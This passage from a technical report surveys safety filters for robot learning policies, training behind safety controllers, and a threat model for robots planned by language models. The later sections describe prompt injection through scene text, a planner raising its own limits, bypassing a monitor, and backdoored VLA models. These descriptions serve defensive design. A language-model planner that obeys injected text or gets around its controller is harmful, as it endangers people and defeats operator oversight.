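The naming model and the detector become part of the safety function, as a policy does when it replaces a factory's light curtain. This puts them on the trusted side of the boundary, although they are no more verifiable than the policy.

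Agarwal's tests suggest that the system is far from meeting industrial standards. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the naming model chose the wrong object, so the filter guarded something harmless instead of the hazard. SafeLIBERO stops each run after at most 27.5 seconds, so the 624 runs took at most 4.8 hours in total, with more than one misnaming per hour. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. A second copy of the model would probably not help, because the model gave the same plausible but wrong name all six times.

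Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception, but Agarwal found that perception accounted for a smaller share. With a filter that protected only the gripper, collisions occurred in 31.3% of SafeLIBERO runs when the filter relied on vision and 21.9% when it was given the obstacle's exact shape and position. So about two thirds of the collisions had other causes, such as parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. The benchmark also counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, even if the robot did not touch it.

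Shared sensors weaken the separation further. In Agarwal's tests on a physical arm, one external camera supplied both the policy and the filter. A dirty lens, or someone deliberately altering what the camera sees, could mislead both at once.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects the policy and the safety filter more closely still. AEGIS's naming model is too slow to run at every step, so this paper's filter, KNOWS, takes the target from inside the VLA model. The model's attention heads weight different parts of the image, and one of them concentrates on the object the gripper is about to approach. KNOWS exempts that object and treats all the others it has detected as obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, it exempts none. Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds.

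The drawback of this speed is that the untrusted policy now helps determine what the filter protects. If the policy fixes on the wrong object, KNOWS may remove protection from the object the gripper is about to hit. In 80 runs where the researchers recorded attention without using it, weak attention to the right object early in the run predicted failure well. The attention signal is therefore likely to be worst in runs that are already going wrong.

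A learned model can also check actions. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained one to score each short sequence of actions before the robot carries it out, and to request another if the score is too low. On test data, it passed 2% of the invalid sequences. In simulation, it raised the policy's success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Such a checker might catch mistakes that no distance formula covers, such as dropping an object. But AEGIS's quadratic program goes wrong only when its inputs or its model of the arm are wrong, while a learned checker can also misjudge a scene that the cameras recorded perfectly. Each check also takes about 184 milliseconds, several hundred times as long as AEGIS's correction.

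These designs differ in what the integrator must retest after an update. With AEGIS, the filter needs retesting after a change to the naming model or detector, but not after a change to the policy, although a new policy may change task success. With KNOWS, the filter also needs retesting after a policy change, because the researchers chose its attention head using four trial runs with π0.5, and a retrained model might need a different one.

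### The rest of the arm and what it holds

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the forearm can sweep a glass off the table while the gripper stays clear. Agarwal covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and includes one constraint for each in the quadratic program. With the same vision system, this lowered the collision rate on SafeLIBERO from 31.3% to 25.2%. The elbow and upper arm remain uncovered. Solving the larger problem takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases, so computing time is no obstacle to wider coverage.

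More conditions leave the arm less room to move. The arm avoided the hazard but failed the task in 1.5% of runs without a filter and in 21.9% with five ellipsoids. Agarwal also had to estimate how the wrist and forearm would move, because the policy commands only the gripper and a separate controller determines how each joint moves.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and any object in its grip. It uses depth cameras to map occupied space, then builds h by solving Poisson's equation with h set to zero on every surface. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and L, a solution is h = x(L − x), which is zero at both walls and largest halfway between them. In three dimensions, the same method produces one smooth function for any arrangement of obstacles, so irregular objects don't have to be approximated by ellipsoids.

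The filter checks h at points spread over the arm's surface, and the researchers thicken the obstacles by the spacing between the points so that the filter doesn't miss a collision between them. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points on a box around it. On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%, the highest among the methods they compared. They also ran the filter on a physical Franka arm with moving obstacles and people interfering. Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is.

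### Hazards that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of a run. If the obstacle then moves towards the arm at speed w, the distance falls at u + w, and the limit becomes

u ≤ αh − w

In the earlier example, with h at 0.20 metres and a gain of 1 per second, an obstacle approaching at 0.10 metres per second reduces the permitted speed from 0.20 to 0.10 metres per second. If it approaches at 0.30, the limit is negative and the arm has to back away. Wilkinson and colleagues include the obstacle's motion in their condition. Agarwal leaves it out and instead updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second by tracking its pixels in the camera image.

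Agarwal tested this in simulation with one stationary and five moving hazards. On average, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS, and raised safe completions from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small physical arm, with a person carrying the hazard across its path, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The moving hazards in the simulation travelled at 50 mm per second, or about 12 mm between updates. A hand reaching in at 2,000 mm per second would travel about half a metre between updates, so the results are little evidence of whether the filter would protect people.

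KNOWS updates every object's position at each step. Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO tasks, and KNOWS had collisions in 27% of runs on average, compared with 71% for a filter that started with exact positions but never updated them. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did somewhat worse than that filter, with collisions in 27% of runs compared with 21%. It uses 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, which leaves almost no extra time if the computer is slower or the table is more crowded.

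Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for example when obstacles close in from two sides. KNOWS then stops the arm. Agarwal's filter instead carries out the policy's original command, so the least trusted component takes control in the hardest situations. Agarwal acknowledges the lack of a safe fallback. Stopping could be unsafe if something is moving towards the arm, but it is easier to defend than carrying out an unchecked command.

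### Safe now, with no way to finish

An arm heading straight for an obstacle may never get round it. The nearest permitted command is the same motion, only slower, so the arm creeps forward and stalls. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a sense of direction. If the policy's planned path runs into the obstacle, their software picks a route to the left or right and chooses the command that minimises

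‖u − u_policy‖² + λ‖u − u_route‖²

The weight λ sets how strongly the route influences the command, and the safety condition stays the same. On SafeLIBERO, safe completions rose from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%. That appears to be 8 more runs out of 320, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rate rose from 41% to 55% on the LIBERO-Object tasks but fell from 74% to 68% on another group.

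English and colleagues correct the whole plan instead of the next command. π0.5 produces ten actions at a time by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. After each step, the method checks the whole planned path for collisions and makes the smallest change that removes them, so the remaining steps can adapt the plan to the correction. The method achieved 82.8% collision-free runs and 81.6% task success, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On the longest tasks, success rose from 44% to 77%. However, the method took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS found them by vision, which may account for some of the advantage. Even with exact positions, the robot collided in 17% of runs.

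The problem is wider than obstacles in the path. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, define a safe dead end as an action that passes the safety check but leaves the policy no chance of finishing the task safely. Another policy might still manage it from the same position. In the simplest version of their theory, the robot should weight each action by

(how likely the policy is to choose it) × (the chance of finishing safely afterwards)

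Suppose the policy gives a 70% probability to pushing forward again and 20% to backing off, and both are safe for the moment. If the chance of finishing safely is 0 after pushing forward and 60% after backing off, multiplying each action's probability by its chance of finishing safely gives 0 and 0.12, so the robot should back off. A filter that selects the nearest safe command would let it push forward.

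A robot cannot calculate the second factor exactly, so the method estimates it from signs such as repeated failed moves. It steps in only when the policy is about to repeat a failed move or breaks a rule, so it misses dead ends that give no such warning. In six simulated settings with mobile household robots, it reduced a cumulative penalty for unsafe events by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of what the policy achieved alone. A comparison method that judged only the next action reduced the penalty by 36% to 88% but lowered task success by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Its runs were also shorter, which left less time for unsafe events to occur.

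Nguyen and colleagues also tried simulating four continuations of each of up to three actions at one early decision in a run, then choosing the action that most often led to a safe finish. Safe completions rose from 48 to 52 out of 172. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports larger gains from a filter that looks ahead using an exact copy of the simulated scene. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight pairings of policy and benchmark. A real robot has no exact copy of its surroundings and would have to build a model of them from cameras and detectors that can misplace an object by several centimetres.

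## What a policy learns when it is trained behind a safety controller

Huang and colleagues trained their robot arms without a filter, and many of the arms could no longer finish the task once the filter was on. One remedy is to train with the safety controller on. This also protects the robot during reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and adjusts to collect more reward. But the policy may come to rely on the controller and behave dangerously without it.

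### 880 agents with the controller on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or to dock one simulated spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. Two of their four safety controllers switched to a backup, and two were safety filters. One of each type used a safe set computed in advance, and the other simulated where a backup controller would take the machine.

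They compared five ways of training:

- no safety controller
- no safety controller, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- a safety controller, with no penalty
- a safety controller, with a penalty for each intervention
- a safety controller, with the corrected action recorded in the training data instead of the proposed one

They also used two learning algorithms. PPO learns only from actions the current policy has just taken, while SAC also reuses older data. They trained ten agents for each combination, each from a different random seed, and then tested each agent in 100 runs with the controller on and off.

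In the docking task, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The safety controller enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The table shows averages for PPO in two dimensions.

| Controller during training | Penalty | Docked, controller on | Docked, controller off | Interventions per run, on | Steps over a limit per run, off |
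|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Switching, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Switching, precomputed safe set | No | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Switching, precomputed safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Filter, precomputed safe set | No | 96% | 23% | 288 | 127 |
| Filter, precomputed safe set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |

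The agents in the first row clearly depended on the controller. With it off, they docked about a third as often and spent 148 of an average 176 steps over a limit. They had probably learned to thrust towards the target and leave the braking to the backup.

The agents in the third row docked almost as often without the controller as with it, but they were speeding for two thirds of the run. A developer who measured only task success would have wrongly concluded that they didn't depend on the controller.

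Agents did not always come to depend on the controller. The pendulum agents trained with PPO and no penalty succeeded in every run whether the controller was on or off, perhaps because a pendulum that is balancing well stays far from its limit. Even within one docking set-up, only some seeds produced dependent agents. Chance also affects comparisons between rows. Hamilton and colleagues trained four separate groups with a penalty and no controller, and these docked in 68% to 93% of runs. Comparing results with the controller on and off is more reliable because it uses the same agents.

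Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results only weakly support this, because SAC agents almost never docked under any condition, so their success rate could not have fallen much.

### Why the policy keeps making corrected mistakes

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem mathematically in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and call it action aliasing. In the earlier gripper example, the filter reduced a command of 0.50 metres per second to 0.20. It would also have reduced a command of 0.30 or 1.00 to 0.20. All three commands produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the slowest.

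A penalty on the size of the correction restores that reason. A common choice is

penalty = w‖u − u_safe‖²

where u is the proposed command, u_safe the corrected one and w a weight. With w = 1, the three commands now cost 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, so smaller violations earn more reward. A fixed penalty per intervention is less informative because it charges all three the same.

The penalty also has to be large enough. Hamilton and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points for each step with an intervention and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, while docking earned 1 point. In the second row of the table, the controller prevented speeding, so 108 interventions lowered the score by only 0.11 points. With the switching controller that used a precomputed safe set, the scores of agents trained without a penalty fall by about 0.1 per intervention, so this controller seems to have acted only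 after the agent was slightly over the limit. At that rate, 108 interventions would lower the score by about 11 points. Hamilton and colleagues credit this type of controller with the best training results, but the heavier penalty may be the real cause. They left the effect of penalty size for later work.

Recording the corrected action failed badly with PPO, although it seems a simpler fix because the policy would learn only from safe examples. Agents trained this way never docked in the set-ups from the table's last four rows, and the pendulum agents lasted only 65 of 200 steps without the controller. PPO's update assumes that the current policy chose the recorded action, but a correction comes from the safety controller. Algorithms that can learn from other controllers' actions are better suited to training on corrections.

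### What the filter keeps out of the training data

A filter also prevents the policy from experiencing close calls. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) separated this problem from action aliasing. They trained simulated robots to cross an arena with obstacles and other robots, then removed the filter.

| Training method | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
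|---|---|---|
| SAC behind the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from corrected actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| The same, plus lessons from the filter | 0% | 7.0% |

The SAC robots reached their goals in every three-robot run, so task success again did not indicate a problem. Learning from corrected actions, with an algorithm suited to such data, removed most of the collisions among three robots. It did not help in the larger team, where robots met crowded situations that the filter had kept out of training.

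The "lessons" in the last row fill that gap. The researchers generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, calculate what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to imitate the filter. Because the states are artificial, no robot has to carry out a dangerous action.

They also prove how close imitation has to be for a robot whose velocity the policy sets directly. If the distance h falls faster than the filter would allow, but by no more than ν, then

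h ≥ −ν/α

at all times, so small errors do not build up. With a gain α of 1 per second and an excess of 0.02 metres per second, the robot goes at most 2 cm past the edge. A 5 cm margin around each obstacle would then prevent a collision. The guarantee depends on the excess staying that small in every state the robot reaches, which is hard to establish for a learned policy.

When their sensors covered only nearby objects, the robots had no collisions in 1,800 runs on the kinds of scene used in training. By the 3/λ reasoning, the collision rate on those scenes is below about 0.17% per run. In 17 of 18 flights with up to five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

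Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because a joint filter for 20 robots needs data from all of them and takes 16.9 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. *CBF-RL* (2025) also trains policies to run without a filter, using both a filter and a reward for safe actions during training. Its Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied that method to teams of robots with inertia, 23% to 67% of runs had a collision. Even where such training works, safety depends on the policy alone once the filter is removed.

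### The case for training through the filter

If the safety filter will always be there, a policy that relies on it may be better than one that doesn't. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind an ideal filter, which blocks every violation and nothing else, can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on when the policy is used.

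In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a small drone to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its permitted area. They filtered its actions during training, penalised the size of each correction and started each run from a state the filter could keep safe. In simulation, the drone broke a limit in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 83% in ordinary training. Its score with the filter on rose from 200 to 214 out of 250, and its commands became less jerky.

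On a physical drone, training through the filter raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking limits scored 312, so most of the gain didn't require training through the filter. The filter was still needed for the extra protection during training.

The simulated policies show what different penalties do to reliance.

| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
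|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy that scored best with the filter on was almost useless once it was turned off. A penalty ten times heavier eliminated this drop on average and lowered the filtered score by about 3 points, though unfiltered scores varied widely. All the policies still broke safety limits with the filter off, even when their scores did not drop. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter on even after training with penalties.

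*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to a simulated G1 humanoid. It trained a neural network as the filter and trained the task policy behind that filter, with no safety penalty in the policy's reward. The robot had to walk at a commanded speed without any part of its body entering areas that represented people.

| Method | Safe runs | Task score |
|---|---|---|
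| Policy trained and run without a filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| The same policy with a cautious conventional filter | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| The same policy with a less cautious filter | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered score. It scored almost the same as the less cautious filter but had about 2 unsafe runs out of 4,096 instead of 12. These results reflect both a different filter and a different way of training. A smaller experiment with a simulated car isolates the effect of the training. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training the policy through the filter, its score fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%.

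The first row reports a separate policy, so it does not show how FAITH's own policy would behave with its filter off. Without a penalty on corrections, there is little reason to expect FAITH's policy to be safe on its own. FAITH's filter is learned and has no formal guarantee, and the physical demonstrations produced no safety statistics.

A policy can safely rely on the filter only if the filter is both present and correct. Earlier cases suggest that this may not hold, since one message can turn off the Nav2 monitor, and Desai's drones crashed when the backup started late. A policy trained for the highest reward behind a filter may also operate as close to danger as the filter allows. In a simple test where the reward favoured moving towards danger, FAITH kept the machine right at the edge of the safe set. An error that puts an obstacle 5 cm too far away is more dangerous for such a policy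 than for one that keeps its distance.

### Testing the policy and the pair

Developers can measure how much a policy relies on the safety controller by running it in simulation from the same starting states, once with the controller on and once with it off. They should record task success, any broken limits, and the time until the first limit is broken. A policy can be usable even if it fails with the controller off. But if it collides in 98% of those runs, the designers should assume that losing the controller will cause an accident, and set the controller's required reliability accordingly.

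A second measure is the number of interventions with the controller on, which can also be counted on a physical robot. This number depends on the controller. Hamilton and colleagues' agents trained with a penalty and no controller broke a limit only about once per docking run. The switching controller with a precomputed safe set intervened on such agents about once per run, but the corresponding filter intervened 135 times because it starts correcting before the limit. Counts are therefore comparable only between runs with the same controller and settings. Developers should also record the size of each correction.

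A change in how often the safety controller overrides a policy can reveal a problem before any accident does. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a heavy penalty for each override. Overrides fell to 0.04% of steps. When the researchers reduced the mass by 30% without retraining, the figure rose to 13.91%. Every run still ended safely, so an accident count would not have shown the change. Varying the mass during training removed the problem.

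Developers need to repeat both tests whenever they change the policy, the safety controller or the robot. Retraining with the same settings but a different random seed can turn an independent policy into a dependent one. Changing the controller also matters because the policy has adapted to its corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same safety filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. Verifying the safety controller alone does not show how it and the policy behave together.

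A low accident rate with the controller on is weak evidence of how safe the policy is alone. Suppose one policy issues an unsafe command once an hour and another does so 1,000 times an hour, and the controller misses one unsafe command in a million. The first policy causes an accident about once in a million hours and the second about once in 1,000, so the second has a 90% chance of completing a 100-hour trial with no accidents. If the controller then fails, the first policy will issue an unsafe command after about an hour on average, and the second after about four seconds.

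## A threat model for a robot planned by a language model

A learned policy can issue unsafe commands by mistake or because an attacker caused it to. The risk of an attack grows when a language model plans the robot's work, because the model reads text from many sources and may treat any of it as an instruction. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents a threat model for a ground robot of this kind. An edge server, a computer on the robot's local network, collects the user's request and descriptions of what the cameras see, and sends them to a language model that another company runs in the cloud. The server then turns the model's plan into commands and sends them to the robot by radio.

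Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model as an untrusted adviser. They never assume its plans are safe, correct or permitted, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Engineers who use runtime assurance treat a learned policy the same way.

### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

The analysis starts from a data flow diagram, which shows how data moves through a system. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes the diagram's four basic elements. Processes are running code, data stores are files or databases, and external entities are people or code outside the designer's control. Data flows connect the other three. Security engineers later added trust boundaries to show where the level of trust changes.

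They then go through the diagram with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The table paraphrases the definitions in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* and adds an example of each threat for the ground robot.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A rogue access point poses as the edge server |
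| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Somebody alters a command on its way to the robot |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | After a collision, nobody can prove whose instruction caused it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | An eavesdropper learns the robot's position and task |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Jamming cuts the radio link |
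| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without permission | The language model gets the server to run a skill outside the mission |

In the scheme that Nagaraja and colleagues use, a process is open to all six threat categories, a data store to four, a data flow to three and an external entity to two. Their diagram has 6 processes, 3 stores, 26 flows and 5 external entities, so a complete check would take 36 + 12 + 78 + 10 = 136 questions. They instead concentrate on the 14 flows where trust changes and the elements at each end of them.

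Ordinary data flow diagrams represent sensors and motors poorly. Liebl and colleagues point out that a sensor could count as a process, a store or an external entity, and that an engineer who is unsure may leave it out. They add a separate element for links between the digital and physical worlds. In an experiment, 12 students used the extended diagrams and 14 used ordinary ones to look for threats to a small companion robot worn on the shoulders. The results suggest that the extension helps people find more attack scenarios. Nagaraja and colleagues instead treat the robot's surroundings as an external entity, so putting up a misleading sign counts as spoofing the environment.

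### Two boundaries and six crossings

One trust boundary encloses the edge server, whose components all have the same administrator. The server runs a user interface, a program that writes prompts for the language model, another that manages the exchange with it, and a third that turns images and sensor data into descriptions of the scene. An orchestrator converts the model's plans into commands. The server also stores the task history, a library of the robot's skills, and the standing instructions and safety rules that go into each prompt.

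The other trust boundary encloses the robot. The user, the language model, an external camera, outside information services and the physical surroundings lie outside both. Data crosses at six places:

1. **User and server:** task instructions go in, and status reports come out.
2. **Server and language model:** the prompt goes out, and a plan comes back.
3. **External camera and server:** video comes in.
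4. **Outside services:** information such as maps or weather comes in. The server can request it, or the language model can do so itself while it plans.
5. **Server and robot:** commands go out by radio, and status messages and sensor data come back.
6. **Robot and surroundings:** the robot acts on the world, and its sensors observe the result.

### Who might attack, and where

Nagaraja and colleagues consider six classes of adversary:

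- somebody within reach of the network, who can read, change or insert messages
- an outside service that returns false or manipulative content
- a compromised source of images, such as the external camera or an object placed in the robot's view
- a user who gives harmful instructions, knowingly or not
- somebody with prolonged access to the robot, who can insert hardware between a sensor and the onboard computer
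- the language model itself, whose output any of the others may have influenced

None of the attackers starts with privileged access to the system's computers, but they can combine their abilities. The analysis excludes physical destruction, tampering with the model's training, and attackers with the resources of a state.

The threats fall into three groups. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords, altered messages and jamming. Adversarial machine-learning threats are inputs that make the vision software misread a scene. In conversational threats, an attacker uses language to make the model ignore its instructions or exceed its task. Specialists usually study the three groups separately. MITRE keeps one catalogue for conventional attacks and another for attacks on machine learning, while the software-security foundation OWASP keeps a list for language models.

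All three families involve the radio link between the server and the robot. An intruder on the network can alter a command in transit. Manipulated sensor data can travel back over the link and mislead the vision software. Text that the robot's camera picks up also travels back over the link, enters the next prompt, and can change the plan that the server sends as commands. A harmful plan that began at any other crossing also reaches the robot over this link, because the diagram shows no other route for commands.

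Encrypting and signing the messages would protect against the intruder but not against a harmful plan, because the genuine server would send the harmful command. The robot therefore has to check what a command would do as well as who sent it.

### Three weaknesses in the design

Nothing between the user and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. The user interface checks the form of a request and the orchestrator checks the form of a plan, but neither checks what the request or plan means. The safety rules are just text in the model's prompt, and nothing enforces them. Safety therefore depends on the model's training, which a manipulative instruction is designed to defeat.

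Images can also act as instructions, because the vision software describes the scene in words and the language model plans from that description. Writing in the scene can therefore change the whole plan, whereas in a conventional robot a misleading image makes the software misidentify an object.

The server has no access to the traffic between the language model and the services the model contacts directly. It receives a finished plan, with no record of any outside content that influenced it. An operator could fix this by routing every such request through the server, where software could at least record and screen the replies.

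Two further problems make these weaknesses worse. Harmful text that gets into the server's stored history can influence later tasks after the attacker has gone. And because no component keeps tamper-evident records, investigators could not trace a dangerous movement to the instruction, plan or image that caused it.

Nagaraja and colleagues based these findings on a diagram of the system. They support each path with published attacks but have not yet tested the complete system on a physical robot. The diagram also shows the robot as a single process, which leaves out any onboard safety controller. Such a controller might block a command to drive at full speed towards a wall even if the server let it through, but both might allow a command to drive slowly into a restricted room.

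### The boundary inside the robot

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) uses four trust zones, and it too puts the onboard software and the controllers in the same zone. To analyse a planner paired with a safety controller, engineers need another trust boundary inside the robot.

A safety controller's position affects how easily a program can bypass it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot as layers with an interface between each layer and the next. Decision software exchanges messages with middleware, the software that connects the robot's programs, and middleware reaches the hardware through device drivers and low-level wiring. If a safety controller checks only the messages, a program with direct access to the drivers can bypass it, much as a program can bypass the Nav2 monitor by writing to the monitor's output channel. A controller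 between the drivers and the motors is harder to bypass.

The robot's ordinary motion controller is no substitute for a safety check. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that controllers assume the commands they receive are feasible. They also warn against relying on a learned model that predicts what will happen next, because a confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look certified as safe.

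The following table applies Nagaraja and colleagues' method to a robot whose planner and safety controller run on separate onboard computers, with one row for each STRIDE category. The table is an illustration created for this report.

| Flow | Threat | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed command from planner to controller | Tampering: a harmful plan leads to a dangerous speed | Controller applies its limits, using its own measurements | Integrator |
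| Regular signal that the planner is working | Denial of service: the signal stops, or a flood of messages hides it | Controller sets a time limit and then makes a suitable stop | Robot maker |
| Request to raise a speed limit | Elevation of privilege: the planner loosens its own limits | Controller accepts changes only from the integrator's account | Integrator |
| Request to pause a check while docking | Spoofing: another program poses as the docking software | Controller verifies the sender and confirms that the robot is at its dock | Integrator |
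| Feedback to the planner after an intervention | Information disclosure: repeated refusals reveal the exact limits | Controller sends the planner only what it needs to continue | Robot maker |
| Record of interventions | Repudiation: somebody deletes the evidence | Controller numbers and signs each entry, and the planner cannot edit them | Operator |

According to Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, every data flow that crosses a trust boundary needs authentication, authorisation and validation. Authentication does little to protect the speed command, because the planner is the genuine sender, so validation is the main protection. For a change of speed limit, authorisation matters most, because the new value may be one that someone else, but not the planner, could reasonably set.

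The time limit on the planner's signal matters because a robot without a fail-safe may keep following its last command indefinitely if it loses its link.

An integrator can turn each row of the table into a test, for example by requesting a higher speed limit from the planner's account or cutting off the planner's signal while the robot is moving, and then confirm that the controller responds correctly. Passing these tests would show that the checks work, but the table does not cover every threat, such as attacks on the controller's own sensors and program.

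### A safe command can still be unauthorised

*AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The language model changes the plan, and the robot delivers the medicine to the wrong people at Station 103 without hitting anyone or exceeding its speed limit.

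Every motion was safe, but the operator had authorised a different delivery. The opposite can happen too, when somebody steps in front of a robot on an authorised route. A safety controller compares a command with the physical situation, whereas an authorisation check compares it with what a particular person has permitted. The design therefore requires each action to pass two separate gates:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms it and signs it digitally.
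2. The language model proposes actions. Software converts each one into a standard format and labels where its values came from.
3. The authorisation gate compares the action with the signed mission.
4. The safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe in the current situation. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

A notice on a wall cannot change the robot's destination, even if the notice is accurate. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission. Riskier actions, such as entering a restricted area, can require approval from several people.

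This design does not require trust in the language model, but it does require trust in other parts, including the software that writes the missions and encodes them for signing, the stored keys, both gates, the register of missions, the clock, the software that estimates the robot's position, and the emergency controller. The core of the prototype is about 1,800 lines of code, which is small enough to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to check a guard completely. The position software and safety gate of a physical robot would add much more code. If the position software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the authorisation gate can approve an action in the wrong room.

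In 240 trials, two language models proposed unauthorised actions 109 times after receiving manipulated information, and the gate refused all 109. The gate's rules are deterministic, so many more trials of the same kind would add little. Mistakes are more likely in the mission itself. In the tests, the robot was meant to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition, so the gate allowed an early return. It refused the same action once the condition was included. The trials used symbolic actions, without a simulator or a physical robot, so they did not test how well the conversion in step 2 would work with real equipment.

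Authorisation has limits that better software would not remove. An authorised operator can sign a harmful mission. An attacker who cannot redirect the robot may still delay it with false notices, because each time the robot refuses one, it can be left waiting for somebody to clarify the mission.

### Attacks that enter through the learned policy

Nagaraja and colleagues exclude tampering with the model's training because the robot's operator does not control training. A company that trains its own vision-language-action model has to consider such tampering. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on these models by whether they happen during training or while the robot is working.

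The weak point in training is the data, because developers often combine demonstrations from many sources and may not have vetted them all. Poisoned data can give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular object, phrase or situation appears. Good results on ordinary tasks are poor evidence that a model has no backdoor, because attackers design backdoors to preserve those results. While the robot is working, attackers can manipulate its instructions, camera images or joint-position readings.

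A safety controller limits excessive speed the same way whether the cause is a backdoor, a misleading image or an ordinary error, but some attacks never produce a command it would reject.

An attack can cause small errors that add up. If it shifts each command by half a millimetre and the policy sends 20 commands a second, the arm can be 10 centimetres off course after ten seconds. A safety filter would still keep the arm away from known obstacles, but the arm might put a part in the wrong place. Other attacks make the model freeze, which leaves the robot motionless and within its speed limits even if somebody urgently needs it to move.

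An authorisation gate could catch some of these failures, but it suits a language-model planner better than a vision-language-action model. A planner names an object and a destination, which software can compare with a signed mission. A vision-language-action model may output only motions, so somebody would have to work out which object the arm is reaching for before the gate could check whether the operator had permitted the action.

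### Where research is concentrated

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. It classifies them by twelve attack surfaces, the places where an attacker first gains influence, and a record can cover several. The table lists nine of the twelve surfaces.

| Attack surface | Attack records, out of 58 | Defence records, out of 61 |
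|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Models, training data and suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control, including forced stops | 5 | 18 |
| The robot's record of its position and surroundings | 4 | 8 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Context and long-term memory | 2 | 2 |

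Defences are concentrated just before the robot moves, where a safety controller works. This is sensible because a check there can catch bad commands from any source. But these defences depend on accurate information about the robot and its surroundings, and only four records study attacks that falsify this information directly.

The gaps matter for the ground robot because its radio link, cloud connection and outside services all belong to the category with only two defence records. Memory is equally neglected, although one false entry could affect many later tasks. Liu and colleagues caution that the counts measure researchers' attention, not the likelihood of attacks. Sensors and actions may attract more studies partly because they are easier to test.

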